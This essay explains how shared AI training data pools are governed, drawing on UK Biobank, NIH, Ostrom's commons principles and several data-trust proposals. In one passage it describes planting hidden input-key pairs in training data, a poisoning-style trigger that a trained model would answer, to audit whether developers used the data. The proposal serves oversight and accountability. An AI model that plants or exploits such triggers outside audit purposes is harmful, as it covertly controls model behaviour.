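# Governing shared training data so that safety obligations travel with it

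## What a shared training data pool is, and what its obligations must survive

A shared training data pool is a collection of data that several organisations assemble and several parties use to train AI models. Hospitals pool scans and diagnoses, for example, and linguists pool recordings of speech. A body called the steward holds the pool, sets its rules and decides who may use it. The people and organisations who supply the data are its contributors, and they often attach conditions, such as using it only for medical research, keeping it secure or deleting it when the project ends. These conditions are much harder to enforce once the data has passed through several organisations and been used to train a model that strangers can download.

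Access to a pool can be open or gated, a distinction Tarkowski and Warso (2024) make in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*. Common Voice, a collection of voice recordings, is open. UK Biobank, which holds biomedical data on British volunteers, is gated. Researchers apply to use its data for a stated purpose, and the steward approves or refuses them. Pools with demanding conditions are usually gated, because a steward who does not know who has the data can hardly check what they do with it.

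In a hypothetical pool, three hospitals and a university combine their heart records: ECG traces, scan reports, diagnoses, and what happened to each patient afterwards. They set up a charity as steward. One record describes a 58-year-old patient of the smallest hospital, who signed a form allowing researchers to use the record to study heart disease. The steward approves a medical software company as a user, and the company signs a data agreement accepting the pool's terms. It merges the pool with records from elsewhere, trains a model that estimates a person's risk of heart failure, and puts the model online for anyone to download. A year later, a life insurer downloads the model and uses it to set premiums. The patient never agreed to that use, although nobody stole the data or the model.

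### What the steward asks for

The charity's terms contain seven kinds of obligation.

| Kind of obligation | What it requires in the heart pool |
|---|---|
| Limit on purpose | Use the records only for research on heart disease |
| Limit on onward sharing | Give no records to anyone outside the approved team |
| Security | Keep the records on encrypted machines, with one login per person |
| Record-keeping | Log who opened which files, and list every dataset made from them |
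| Deletion | Destroy all copies when the project ends or a patient withdraws |
| Incident reporting | Tell the steward within a day about any leak |
| Safety of the resulting model | Test whether the model can reproduce patient records, and withhold it if it can |

Stewards combine these in different ways. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a controlled-access archive of genetic data. NIH's *dbGaP Approved User Code of Conduct* bans users from passing data to anyone outside the approved request and requires them to follow security practices and report accidental releases. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data* (2026), a design for sharing data in vocational education, sets finer limits, with separate ones for purpose, operations, redistribution and time. A provider can permit model training but forbid anyone to display the source text, or can grant access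 that lapses automatically after twelve months.

Some of these duties are harder to check than others. An auditor can inspect a company's security and read any logs it kept. Deletion is harder to verify because the auditor would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere, including on devices the company didn't disclose. Limits on purpose are also hard to check, because a company can use the same file for both permitted research and product development.

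The duty on the model differs from the other six because it applies to something the user made, not something the steward supplied. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, for example, a company that trains a model on participant-level data (records with one entry per person) may license that model to others unless it could return copies of those records, generate equivalent ones, or otherwise give an outsider something comparable to working with the records. The company has to make that judgement itself, so the rule relies heavily on the party with the most to gain from a favourable answer. Such a duty might also protect more than privacy. The steward of a pool of virus data would worry more about what the model could help someone do.

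### Following one record down the chain

The condition a patient attached to their consent can be lost before the record leaves the hospital, because the signed form is in a filing system, the heart data is in a database, and an export copies only the database. Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *CANDOR*, describe a real case of the kind of mismatch this can produce. They assembled 61 speech datasets for research on dysarthria, a speech impairment that follows neurological injury or disease. One dataset, in the Ghanaian language Akan, has an open licence, but the speakers' consent form limits the recordings to training a speech recognition model, so anyone who reads only the licence will be wrong about what the speakers agreed to. Muller and colleagues hold the participants' own consent records for few of the 61 datasets, and mostly rely on the approval that the original institution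 obtained.

The steward now has four sets of terms and wants to combine them into one standard agreement. If that agreement broadens "heart disease" to "health research", it drops the patient's limit, and later users won't know to respect it. The steward also sensibly removes names to protect privacy, but unless somebody keeps a key linking the record to the patient, nobody can find the record when the patient asks to withdraw.

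At the company, the agreement binds the institution, but employees, contractors and interns handle the files. Someone may borrow a colleague's login and export the data, which is how some UK Biobank records were offered on a Chinese marketplace in 2026, according to UK Biobank (2026). UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* covers a more innocent route, in which researchers publish their analysis scripts, as some journals require, and put participants' data in a public repository along with the code.

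Next, to build the company's merged dataset, an engineer maps the pool's columns onto the company's own format. That format has no column for consent terms, so they are dropped, and the patient's record becomes one row among millions, alongside rows the company bought with no restrictions. Such merging is ordinary practice. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) looked at general-purpose AI models trained on brain recordings and found developers combining clinical archives with data from consumer headsets. Emotiv, a neuromarketing and consumer wellness company, trained such a model on a Temple University hospital archive and its proprietary data. An engineer who keeps every consent column still has to decide which terms govern the combined file. The datasets in CANDOR alone came under 24 types of licence.

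Training then gradually adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, so that its predictions fit the training examples more closely. The finished weights have no row for the patient, but the model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data, a failure that researchers call memorisation.

Most agreements cover data, and it is often unclear whether a model's weights count as data. Muller and colleagues reviewed the 26 agreements and licences behind their collection and found that the great majority do not address what happens to the terms when someone makes something new from the data. The agreement for their largest source of dysarthric speech does address this, in the developer's favour. Under that agreement, a model counts as "Results", not "Data", as long as it includes no more than a minimal portion of the recordings, and the developer may publish it and use it commercially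 even after the agreement ends. Another agreement extends its prohibition to any derived data, for any purpose, which Muller and colleagues read as broad enough to cover a trained model. Some open licences include a share-alike clause, which obliges anyone who builds on the material to share the result on the same terms, but Tarkowski and Warso doubt that such clauses remain valid at later stages of an AI system's development.

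Training general-purpose models also removes an unwritten protection for patients. Older medical models needed labelled examples of the one thing they were to detect, so, as Hanley and colleagues point out, seizure recordings went into models about seizures. A general-purpose model needs no such labels and can take in recordings made for any reason, before its eventual uses are decided. A patient who signed a broad consent form twenty years ago can no longer rely on the technology's narrowness to limit how their recordings are used.

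Deleting the record doesn't solve the problem either. If the patient withdraws after the model's release, the hospital, the steward and the company can all delete their copies, but the model's weights stay the same. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, found the same gap in the arts. Members of the TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative, can withdraw their work from its archive, but there is no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model trained on it. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes standard practice as gathering all the data in one place and deciding once what to include. It proposes instead training separate parts of a model on separate data, so that a developer can remove a part later when the right to use its data expires.

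The insurer, at the end of the chain, signed nothing, holds no patient records, and may not know that the pool exists. Hanley and colleagues imagine a close parallel, in which academics release a brain model for research and a surveillance firm turns it into a product that tracks employees' stress and attention at work. The scenario is hypothetical, but Neurosity, a neurotechnology start-up, has openly released a brain model that it built with the Temple University data. Contributors can lack a say in how a model is reused even when they agreed to the project at the start. Fifteen British choirs recorded a dataset for the Serpentine gallery's Choral Data Trust and consented to training, but Perry and colleagues note that the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition.

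The borrowed login and the leaked script are clear breaches of the data agreement, but the other losses can all happen while the company complies with its written terms. Harsher penalties for breach would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Why data is hard to bind

Data is easy to copy. CommonPool is a very large set of links to web images, with their captions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of the family of datasets that includes CommonPool, half a million of them in October 2024 alone. CommonPool's curators meant it for academic research and did not condone its use for training models that companies deploy, but they released it under a licence that allows commercial use. Rewriting that licence now would do little about the copies people already have.

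Data is also what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. This makes pooling attractive, since a hospital that contributes its records still has them, but it also hides misuse. When a herder puts too many cattle on a shared pasture, the neighbours see the grass getting shorter. Elinor Ostrom's rules for managing shared resources grew out of cases like that one. When a company uses heart records for a forbidden purpose, the hospitals don't notice because their records haven't changed.

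The last property is that nobody can take back a leaked copy. Researchers have repeatedly uploaded UK Biobank data by accident to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* the steward had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. A notice can get data removed from a public page, but it doesn't remove copies that visitors have already saved. Copies held by approved researchers are also a problem, because until mid-2024 these researchers could download much of UK Biobank's data to their own machines. The steward's oversight committee now wants those copies removed "as far as possible", which is probably the most anyone could promise.

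Model weights are themselves a kind of data and share all three properties. Standard training also spreads every record's influence through the same numbers, so no one can remove a single patient's influence by editing the file. Some stewards have responded by withholding models. NIH paused the sharing of generative models trained on its controlled-access human genomic data, out of concern that they may memorise and leak it.

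### What can carry an obligation

Four things can carry an obligation along the chain. A contract binds only those who sign it, so the company owes the steward what the data agreement requires, but the insurer owes nothing. A law can bind anyone who holds the data, but only where it applies and is enforced. Technical confinement keeps the records on machines the steward controls, so users run their analysis there and take away only the results. Marks and records, such as a licence tag inside a file or a log of every transfer, let an investigator work out later where a copy came from and on what terms it was shared, but they do not prevent violations.

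A stated wish is not among the four. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) counts social norms among the means of governing data, alongside law and technical standards. Norms may well be effective among researchers who expect to work together again, but they are less effective among strangers. Creative Commons has proposed CC Signals, which creators can use to ask that any model trained on their work be open to all, but as Perry and colleagues observe, the request binds only those who choose to honour it. An insurer that found a useful model online has little reason to do so.

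Confinement comes closest to making misuse impossible, and a steward can confine models as well as records. UK LLC, which runs a secure research environment for British health and social research, had a policy in May 2026 of letting no AI model leave that environment. In the invented pool, that rule would have stopped the insurer, but it would also have stopped every hospital outside the pool from using the model on its own patients, even though the contributors gave their records to help patients.

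## Ostrom's rules for shared resources, applied to data

Contracts, laws, confinement and transfer logs only help if somebody writes sensible rules, notices when people break them and responds. Some communities have governed their own fishing grounds, forests and irrigation canals this way for centuries. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, identified what the successful ones had in common, and several proposals for governing AI training data build on her findings.

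Ostrom was replying to Garrett Hardin, an ecologist who argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it. A herder who puts one more cow on a common pasture gets all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass, so each herder keeps adding cows. Many policy analysts concluded that only private owners or the state could prevent the ruin. But Hardin had described a pasture with no rules, and Ostrom found many communities that had made rules and followed them. She studied common-pool resources, which are costly to fence off and shrink as people use them.

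### Neighbours who can see each other

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the irrigated farmland around Valencia, Spain, where farmers have run their own canals for at least 550 years. When water is low, the farms along a canal take it in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn is coming works close to the canal and can easily see what the farmer ahead is doing. The farmers elect an officer, who must own and farm land on the same canal and who hires guards. Anyone with a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or the officer can take it to a water court, which meets without lawyers every Thursday outside the cathedral.

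Records of fines survive from fifteenth-century Castellón, which had a similar system. Ostrom estimated that its roughly 1,000 irrigators had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, or under 1%. Guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would put the rate near 3%. The usual fine was a few pennies at most. Farmers brought about a third of the cases themselves, and the accuser kept a third of the fine. Because the fines were too small to be much of a deterrent, the system seems to have worked because guards and neighbours were likely to catch thieves.

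Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from cases like these, features that long-lived systems tend to share and failed ones tend to lack. They don't guarantee success. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she stressed that only some groups manage to govern themselves. One reason is that people benefit from rules even if they leave the work of writing and enforcing them to others.

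The evidence for Ostrom's principles is good for natural resources but much thinner for data. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. According to *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022), researchers had done only limited research on how well the principles fit open data and open-source software.

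### The eight principles in a data pool

In the heart pool that the three hospitals and the university set up, the nearest equivalents would look like this.

| Principle | On land or water | In the heart pool | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish and where the fishery ends | The charity lists its approved users and its files | Only until someone downloads a copy |
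| Rules that fit local conditions, with burdens in line with benefits | Villagers cut fodder only in season, and every household helps with upkeep | Sensitive records carry stricter terms, and users give something back, such as corrected labels | Partly: terms can match risk, but the data never runs low, so users feel no pressure to give back |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | Hospitals, patients and users elect the charity's board | Partly: patients are hard to gather, and the insurer's customers have no vote |
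| Monitoring | Guards answer to the users, or the users do the guarding | Auditors check who opened which files | Yes on the charity's machines, hardly at all on a company's |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence | The charity warns, then suspends, then excludes | Partly: an excluded company may still have its copy |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Farmers go to a weekly water court | A panel rules on disputed uses and withdrawals | Yes among members, but the insurer never agreed to it |
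| Freedom to organise | The state lets users make their own rules | The law recognises the charity and its agreements | Mostly, within the limits of data protection law |
| Nested layers | Each canal has its own officers, and a joint body handles the river | Each hospital governs its own records, and the charity governs the pool | Yes, if each layer passes its conditions on |

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) adapts all eight principles to data. Most of the team came from the Ostrom Workshop, a research centre at Indiana University. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the paper. The adapted principles mostly keep close to Ostrom's wording, but two of the changes show where her principles fit data poorly.

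Applying Ostrom's rules to data changes how boundaries are drawn. A fishery's boundary is a line on a map, whereas Ruhaak and colleagues define a data pool's boundary by its purpose, its values and the people it serves. That is sensible because data has no physical edge, but it makes the boundary much harder to police. A steward can't see a company switch from heart research to product development the way a warden can see a boat enter a closed fishery.

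The other change is to the freedom to organise, by which Ostrom meant that governments should let users make their own rules. Ruhaak and colleagues use the principle to check whether the pool's decisions comply with data protection law, which nearly reverses it. They have good reason to, because villagers who overcut their forest mostly hurt themselves, but the users of a data pool can hurt patients who have no part in running it. Outside law has to protect those patients.

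### Where the analogy fails

Data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so overuse can't deplete the heart pool as it can a fishery. The pool fails when a user puts the records to a forbidden purpose, a copy leaks, or the hospitals stop contributing. Quotas and closed seasons, which fisheries rely on heavily to prevent overuse, don't help with any of these failures.

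Photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, show that a shared resource can cause harm even when using it takes nothing away. Tarkowski and Warso (2023) recount in *AI_Commons* that researchers gathered about 100 million openly licensed photographs from the site in 2014. A consortium of research institutions and companies later used 3 million of them to make MegaFace, a dataset for training and testing face recognition. Developers used datasets of this kind in hundreds of projects, some of them for surveillance or the military. Some dataset makers ignored licence terms such as crediting the photographer, but the main complaint was about privacy and surveillance, which a copyright licence does not cover. When someone at a workshop on the affair asked who had failed, the answer was that everyone had.

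Misuse of shared data also harms people who can't easily detect it. In Valencia, a thief takes water that the next farmer needs, so that farmer has good reason to keep watch. When a company misuses heart records, the patients suffer, but they can't see what happens on the company's machines. Other approved users are more likely to hear about the misuse, but they lose nothing unless a scandal closes the pool, so they have little reason to report it.

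Users would struggle to monitor one another even if they wanted to, because nobody outside a company can see what it does with a copy on its private server, whereas fishers can see one another's boats. Ostrom could estimate the rate of water theft because the rotation fixed how often each farmer had a chance to steal. Once users have downloaded the data, its steward can't make a similar estimate, because it can't count how often they break the rules or how often they have the chance to.

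This secrecy may also make honest users less willing to follow the rules. Ostrom found that people keep following burdensome rules as long as they believe that most others do too. In laboratory experiments she describes in the 2009 chapter, participants overharvested a shared resource when they acted anonymously and could not talk, but not when they could talk face to face. Users of a large data pool are closer to the anonymous group, since most of them will never meet.

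Downloading also breaks down the distinction between harvesting from a resource and selling rights to it. Ostrom and Edella Schlager, a fellow political scientist, divided ownership into five rights: to enter a resource, to harvest from it, to manage it, to exclude others from it, and to sell or lease any of these rights. Many of the lasting communities Ostrom studied let members harvest but not sell their rights. This works for a fishery because a catch is only part of it, but a user who downloads the heart pool has a copy of the whole pool and can pass it on even if the agreement forbids it. A steward can restore the distinction through confinement, which lets users enter the pool but not harvest from it.

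### The reply from students of knowledge

Ostrom knew that information differs from physical resources such as fish, but in 2007 she and Charlotte Hess, a specialist in information commons, argued that her framework could still apply to it. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) summarises the argument in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, storing a dataset, documenting it and tracking its origins take labour and equipment, which run short even though the data does not. At the heart pool, a clerk who spends the week answering withdrawal requests can't also correct mislabelled scans. If every user takes from the pool and nobody helps maintain it, its quality declines.

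Three legal scholars, Michael Madison, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg, adapted the framework further. A fishery exists before anyone makes rules for it, but people have to build a pool of knowledge, and often the sharing arrangement creates the resource. The heart pool didn't exist until the hospitals agreed on terms. So these scholars study each case by asking who set the boundaries and how, who contributes, how open the pool is and what resulted. For a steward, this means the access rules also help determine what data the pool will contain, because a hospital that distrusts them won't share its records.

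These replies answer part of the objection. They explain how a data pool can decay through neglect or too few contributions, and Ostrom's principles on sharing burdens and making decisions together apply fairly directly to that problem. They don't solve the problem of misuse on a private server, because a company that trains a forbidden model on its own copy uses none of the steward's labour or storage.

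Making a dataset open does not provide the governance it may need, as Garrido-Merchán's comparison of two open collections illustrates. Volunteers built Common Voice by recording speech for the purpose, and it is among the clearest examples of people producing training data together. LAION-5B, a vast collection of images and captions from the web, came with disputes about consent and harmful content, and it originally had no monitoring or sanctions to deal with them.

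### Four proposals for AI training data

Ruhaak and colleagues offer the least prescriptive of the main proposals. For each principle, they give designers questions about the data and matters such as money, contributors' time and conduct on the community's forum, and each community writes its own answers. They do insist that users actively take part in monitoring, and that sanctions reflect intent and harm, so that a careless upload and a deliberate sale do not get the same penalty. They also want a pool to decide in advance which disputes it will settle itself and which it will take to court. The framework helps a group that already wants to govern itself, but it has no way to make an unwilling company cooperate.

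Open Future, a European think tank, published a more institutional scheme, the white paper in which Tarkowski and Warso distinguish open from gated pools. They set out six principles:

- share as much as possible, with restrictions where necessary
- document the data
- respect the choices of the people who supplied it or whom it describes
- protect the pool from users who take without giving back
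- keep up its quality
- set up a trusted institution and involve the community

The trusted institution would do most of the enforcement, which includes granting permissions, monitoring use, enforcing licences and negotiating with AI developers. Compared with Ostrom's list, the six principles cover more about documentation and quality and less about what happens after a breach. None of them provides for graduated penalties or a court for disputes between members.

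BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, had to govern real data to train its language model, BLOOM. Its governance group's design, described in Jernite, Rogers and colleagues' *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022), divides the steward's job among several organisations. Providers, such as a newspaper or an archive, supply the data. Hosts in different countries store it and decide whom to serve, so a local body can deal with local law and complaints. Developers request data from the hosts. A central organisation, advised by lawyers and advocacy groups, offers template agreements and a place for everyone to negotiate.

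Obligations travel through this network by what Jernite and colleagues call contractual flow-down. A provider's contract with a host states the provider's restrictions. The host's contract with a developer must repeat those restrictions and add any of the host's own. It also forbids the developer to pass the data on, and may require the developer to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed period. If a journalist asks a host to remove an article, the host deletes it, and the article disappears from the developer's data at the next refresh, provided the developer discards the old copy.

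This is the most direct attempt among the four to make conditions follow data from one holder to the next. It would have stopped the heart pool's standard agreement from dropping the patient's condition that the data be used only for heart disease. Its weakness is enforcement. The central organisation isn't a party to any of the contracts, so a provider who suspects a developer of cheating must depend on the host to act, and the host may be unable to inspect the developer's servers.

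Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, go furthest in trying to control what developers do. They propose a national public data trust, whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would scrape the internet, collect other data such as human ratings of model answers, and license all of it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The licence could also impose duties about the safety of the developer's model. A developer might have to submit to audits, for example, or offer its model only through an online service with limits on use instead of releasing the weights.

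The trust would have to check that developers keep their promises, and Chan and colleagues describe a way it might do so. Before handing over a dataset, the trust would hide pairs in it, each an input and a matching key. A model trained on the dataset should respond to the input with the key, which a model trained on other data would almost never do. The idea is plausible because researchers have made a model give a chosen caption for an image by altering just 0.01% of its training data. But Chan and colleagues were unsure whether any method could plant the pairs reliably without harming the model or letting developers find them.

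The hidden pairs would show that a developer used the trust's data, but not that it used nothing else. To show that as well, the developer would save its model's weights at intervals during training (W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on) and record which data it used between saves. The trust would test whether W₀ is random, since non-random starting weights could conceal earlier training. It would then choose some intervals, repeat the training from Wᵢ on the recorded data and compare the result with Wᵢ₊₁. A large difference would mean that the developer's record is false. Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model again, so the trust would have to sample, and in 2023 no sampling method had a formal guarantee against cheating.

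A developer could still pass these tests, then train the model further on forbidden data and release that version. A cloud company hosting the model could catch this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the released weights with that of the weights the trust approved. But Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little if the developer runs its own hardware and nobody else has the final weights. They also accept that developers would need their own copies of the data to train on, so the trust could punish a leak only after discovering it.

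| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who monitors | What sanction exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla and Ostrom Workshop translation | The community that supplies and uses the data | Users, or monitors who answer to them | A graduated scale that each community writes for itself |
| Open Future's six principles | A trusted institution, with its community | The institution | Enforcement of licence terms |
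| BigScience's design | Rights-holders, providers and hosts, each adding terms | No dedicated monitor | A contract claim by whichever party signed with the offender |
| Public data trust | A public board that reports to the legislature | The trust, with help from cloud companies | Legal action if the law requires the trust's permission, otherwise loss of a certificate |

The trust has the strongest monitor and potentially the strongest sanction, but it is the furthest from what Ostrom studied. Valencia's farmers elect the officer who polices them, whereas trustees would decide on behalf of the millions of people whose online writing made up the trust's data. Chan and colleagues recognise that companies or governments might capture the board, and they suggest conflict-of-interest rules and independence like that of central banks. In effect, they are proposing a regulator that holds data. In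 2023, they knew of no initiative to build such a trust for training data.

### The case against a commons

Critics of the commons approach can point out that a community small enough for its members to watch one another may be too small to supply a useful pool of data. Eighty-four Valencian farmers met to approve their canal rules in 1435, and even Castellón had only about 1,000 households. Training a large language model can require trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), more than any group of that size could write. BigScience had over 1,000 participants and still lacked people fluent in some languages, which limited what its text collection could cover.

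Larger groups seem to lose the features that made Ostrom's communities work. Garrido-Merchán judges that a big data cooperative struggles to audit its members. In a federated consortium, whose members train a shared model without moving their data, the only sanction is to expel a member who cheats. Agreement gets harder too. In October 2023 Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, asked its community how to respond to AI training. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons*, one group of participants wanted Creative Commons to stick to its core mission, another wanted it to become an active watchdog, and a third wanted compulsory permission for the use of traditional knowledge and a share of the benefits from commercial models.

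Ostrom's principle of nested layers lets small groups police their own members and then join a larger body. This probably works for contributors, because a hospital can supervise its own staff. It works less well for users, because a company that receives the combined pool belongs to none of the small groups.

The objection also depends on what the model is for, because the conflict between policing and size is serious for general-purpose models but much milder for specialised ones. Tarkowski and Warso describe Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit that collected voice recordings from its own community and used them to build a language model for educational apps. It wrote its own licence to keep the community in control. A few hospitals might likewise hold enough records for a useful model of heart failure.

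A harder problem is that the largest developers may not need to join. Chan and colleagues think banning web scraping is infeasible, and researchers and archivists also rely on it. They expect the trust to be better at collecting and documenting data than all but the richest companies, so the richest have the least reason to accept its conditions. Some of those companies also hold huge amounts of their own users' data. Models can now generate training data too, which Chan and colleagues saw as a reason to set up the trust early, while control of human data still gave bargaining power. Without a law requiring developers to get the trust's permission, the trust could regulate mid-sized companies but not the most powerful ones.

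Chan and colleagues aim to correct the power of big companies over the public, so they are less concerned about small teams and open-source developers. A steward mainly worried about dangerous data couldn't make an exception for them, because a small team could also train a harmful model.

Both kinds of developer can avoid a pool's conditions most easily when its contents are also on the open web. But a company can't scrape hospital records such as ten years of ECG traces and patient outcomes, and synthetic records would be a doubtful substitute without real ones to check them against. The company has to apply to the steward, who can set conditions before releasing anything.

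## Admitting users: access committees and data agreements

UK Biobank has set such conditions since it opened to researchers in 2012. By mid-2024 it had supplied copies of its data to more than 4,000 projects. Its admission procedure is the same for universities and companies, in Britain or abroad, and shows how much a steward can find out about users before giving them data.

### From registration to deletion

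UK Biobank checks the institution first. According to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), written after the marketplace listings of that April, an institution must have a track record of legitimate health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Each researcher then registers separately. The *Access Procedures* (2022) require a CV, a list of peer-reviewed publications and details of the researcher's department, which staff use to confirm that the person is a genuine researcher and works where they claim to.

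Next, the lead researcher describes the project's question, methods and expected value to public health, and provides a plain-language summary that UK Biobank publishes. Until about 2016, applicants had to name a specific question and received only the data for it. UK Biobank now accepts exploratory projects with no hypothesis, as long as their scope is "definable". It will reject a request "to study anything about everything". Staff question the science only if it looks untenable, absurd or unethical.

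At UK Biobank, staff scientists can approve ordinary requests for data and simply list them for the access committee, but they must refer proposed refusals and unusual or contentious projects to it. The committee also considers every request for blood or other samples, and every request to contact participants again, because samples run out and participants lose patience with being contacted. Data isn't used up, so the steward of a pool that holds only data would have to choose cases for the committee by how much harm they could do.

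Users don't need their own ethics approval because UK Biobank holds a general approval that covers their projects. Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford University, reviews applications, and the access committee sends some to an ethics committee or a panel of participants.

The institution then has 90 days to pay the fee and sign the data agreement, which is not negotiable. The lead researcher signs only to confirm having read it. Under UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), the institution may use the data only for the approved project. It may not pass the data on or try to identify anyone, and it must report a suspected leak within 24 hours. If it hires an outside firm to process the data, it must check the firm's record and hold the firm to equivalent terms. The agreement names Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, as a firm that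 would not qualify.

The agreement normally caps the institution's liability at the access fee. The cap doesn't apply if the institution shares the data without permission, tries to identify participants, causes a leak or breaks the data protection clause, for example by using participants' records for an unapproved purpose. Participants can't enforce these terms because the agreement rules out claims by anyone who didn't sign it.

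Once a year, each institution reports who has access and declares that it is complying with the agreement. If the report is late, UK Biobank suspends access. It also checks the project's publications and patents against the approved scope, and the authors' names against its register. Users must try to publish their findings and must return the data behind published findings so that others can build on it. The agreement lasts three years, but UK Biobank can extend it repeatedly, so a project may run for nine years or more. At the end, the institution must destroy its copy of the data and confirm in writing that it has done so.

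### The Five Safes

UK Biobank organises these controls around the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a four-part model published by the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003.

| Part | The question for a steward | UK Biobank's main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | It approves only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will the users follow the rules? | It vets every researcher |
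| Safe data | Could someone identify a person from the records? | It removes names and other identifiers |
| Safe settings | Does the place where users work prevent misuse? | It writes security requirements into the agreement |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | It reviews publications |

The framework is useful because a strong control in one row can make up for a weak one in another. For example, a steward might let trusted people see detailed records if they view them only in a locked room. But UK Biobank's measures in the last two rows were weak for most of its history. A contract that requires security doesn't make a setting secure unless somebody checks, and reviewing a publication does nothing to control files the researcher already has. In March 2026, medConfidential, a campaign group for medical privacy, complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that nobody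 had independently assessed whether UK Biobank met the framework. The listings appeared the next month. UK Biobank's defence is that today's secure computing platforms did not exist in 2012, which is fair for the early years but less so for the later ones.

The Five Safes framework still informs official guidance. In July 2026 the UK government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how publicly funded holders of genetic data should decide who gets access. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes the guidance's security measures as based on the Five Safes, alongside controls on international access.

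### How NIH admits users

At NIH, a researcher files a data access request that describes the intended use, and an official signs it on behalf of the researcher's institution. A data access committee compares the request with the limits on the dataset's use, which usually come from the participants' consent forms. The researcher and the institution also accept a contract called the Data Use Certification, which forbids them to transfer the data to anyone else.

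UK Biobank can apply one test to every request because all its participants joined the same study. NIH holds data from many studies with different consent forms, so its committees have to check each request against the consent given for each dataset. The heart pool would need this kind of review, since one hospital's patients may have agreed only to heart research and another's to any medical research.

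In December 2025 NIH proposed a common minimum standard, the Controlled-Access Data Policy. The draft (NIH, 2025) lists 11 types of human data that NIH-funded institutions would have to protect, including genetic data, personal health data, precise locations and images of the face or head. An institution could share these openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open release and a review found very low risk, or if federal law or an international agreement provided for it. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026.

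The draft also sets minimum requirements for controlled access. A repository must review requests before releasing data, confirm who is asking, restrict sharing with "countries of concern" and meet a recognised security standard. A site that only makes users register doesn't qualify. The requirements don't oblige a repository to check what users do with the data afterwards. The draft does cite a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively.

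### What a steward can check

| Step | What the steward can verify | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the institution | Its existence, country and research record | That it supervises its staff |
| Registering the researcher | Name, employer and publications | That nobody else uses the login |
| Reviewing the project | That the stated purpose fits the rules | That the stated purpose is the real one, and the only one |
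| Signing the agreement | That an authorised official signed | That the people handling the data follow it |
| Reading the annual report | That it arrived and the names match the register | What it says about storage and use |
| Reading publications | That published work fits the approved scope | Anything the user doesn't publish |
| Receiving confirmation of deletion | That someone sent it | That no copies remain |

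A steward can verify mostly what is true on the day it admits a user, and it relies on trust mainly for what happens afterward. Two of the three marketplace listings came from borrowed logins, so more thorough background checks on registered researchers would not have prevented them.

Institutions fill in the declarations themselves, once a year, although UK Biobank describes them as a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. An audit would be better evidence, but the 2022 agreement allows one only if UK Biobank reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred at the institution, and then no more than once a year. This rules out random inspections. The Oversight Committee now wants to audit a selection of institutions on whether they deleted their data, and believes the agreement allows this. Under the 2022 wording, that seems to depend on whether a missing confirmation of deletion counts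 as a serious incident.

Even the easiest checks lapsed. In June 2026, about 700 institutions with expired agreements still had not confirmed that they had deleted the data, though a steward can identify such institutions by comparing a list of expired agreements with a list of letters received.

UK Biobank has since found a way to put pressure on data users. It closed its cloud platform after the listings, and *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice from its chief executive, said that only institutions with complete training, annual reports and deletion confirmations would regain access. A steward can refuse access without going to court, and the refusal hurts any user who still needs the data. But the steward still gets only a written confirmation, so it learns who is willing to sign one but can't tell who has deleted the files.

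### Which terms would suit a pool for general AI models

The identity checks, the ban on onward sharing, the 24-hour deadline for reporting leaks and the duty to bind contractors would carry over with little change. That last duty matters because many AI developers train on computers rented from cloud companies. Removing the cap on liability matters even more for a large developer than for a university, because the developer would hardly notice losing its access fee. A standard, non-negotiable agreement would also stop the biggest applicants from bargaining their way out of the rules, though they might choose not to apply.

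A requirement to return results would be much harder to carry over to a commercial pool. Under UK Biobank's guidance on AI, a model's weights are results that the developer must return for other researchers to use. An academic team may lose little by this, but a company that sells a general model would be giving its main product to its competitors, so it would probably not apply for access. The pool's steward might ask for the results of safety tests instead of the weights.

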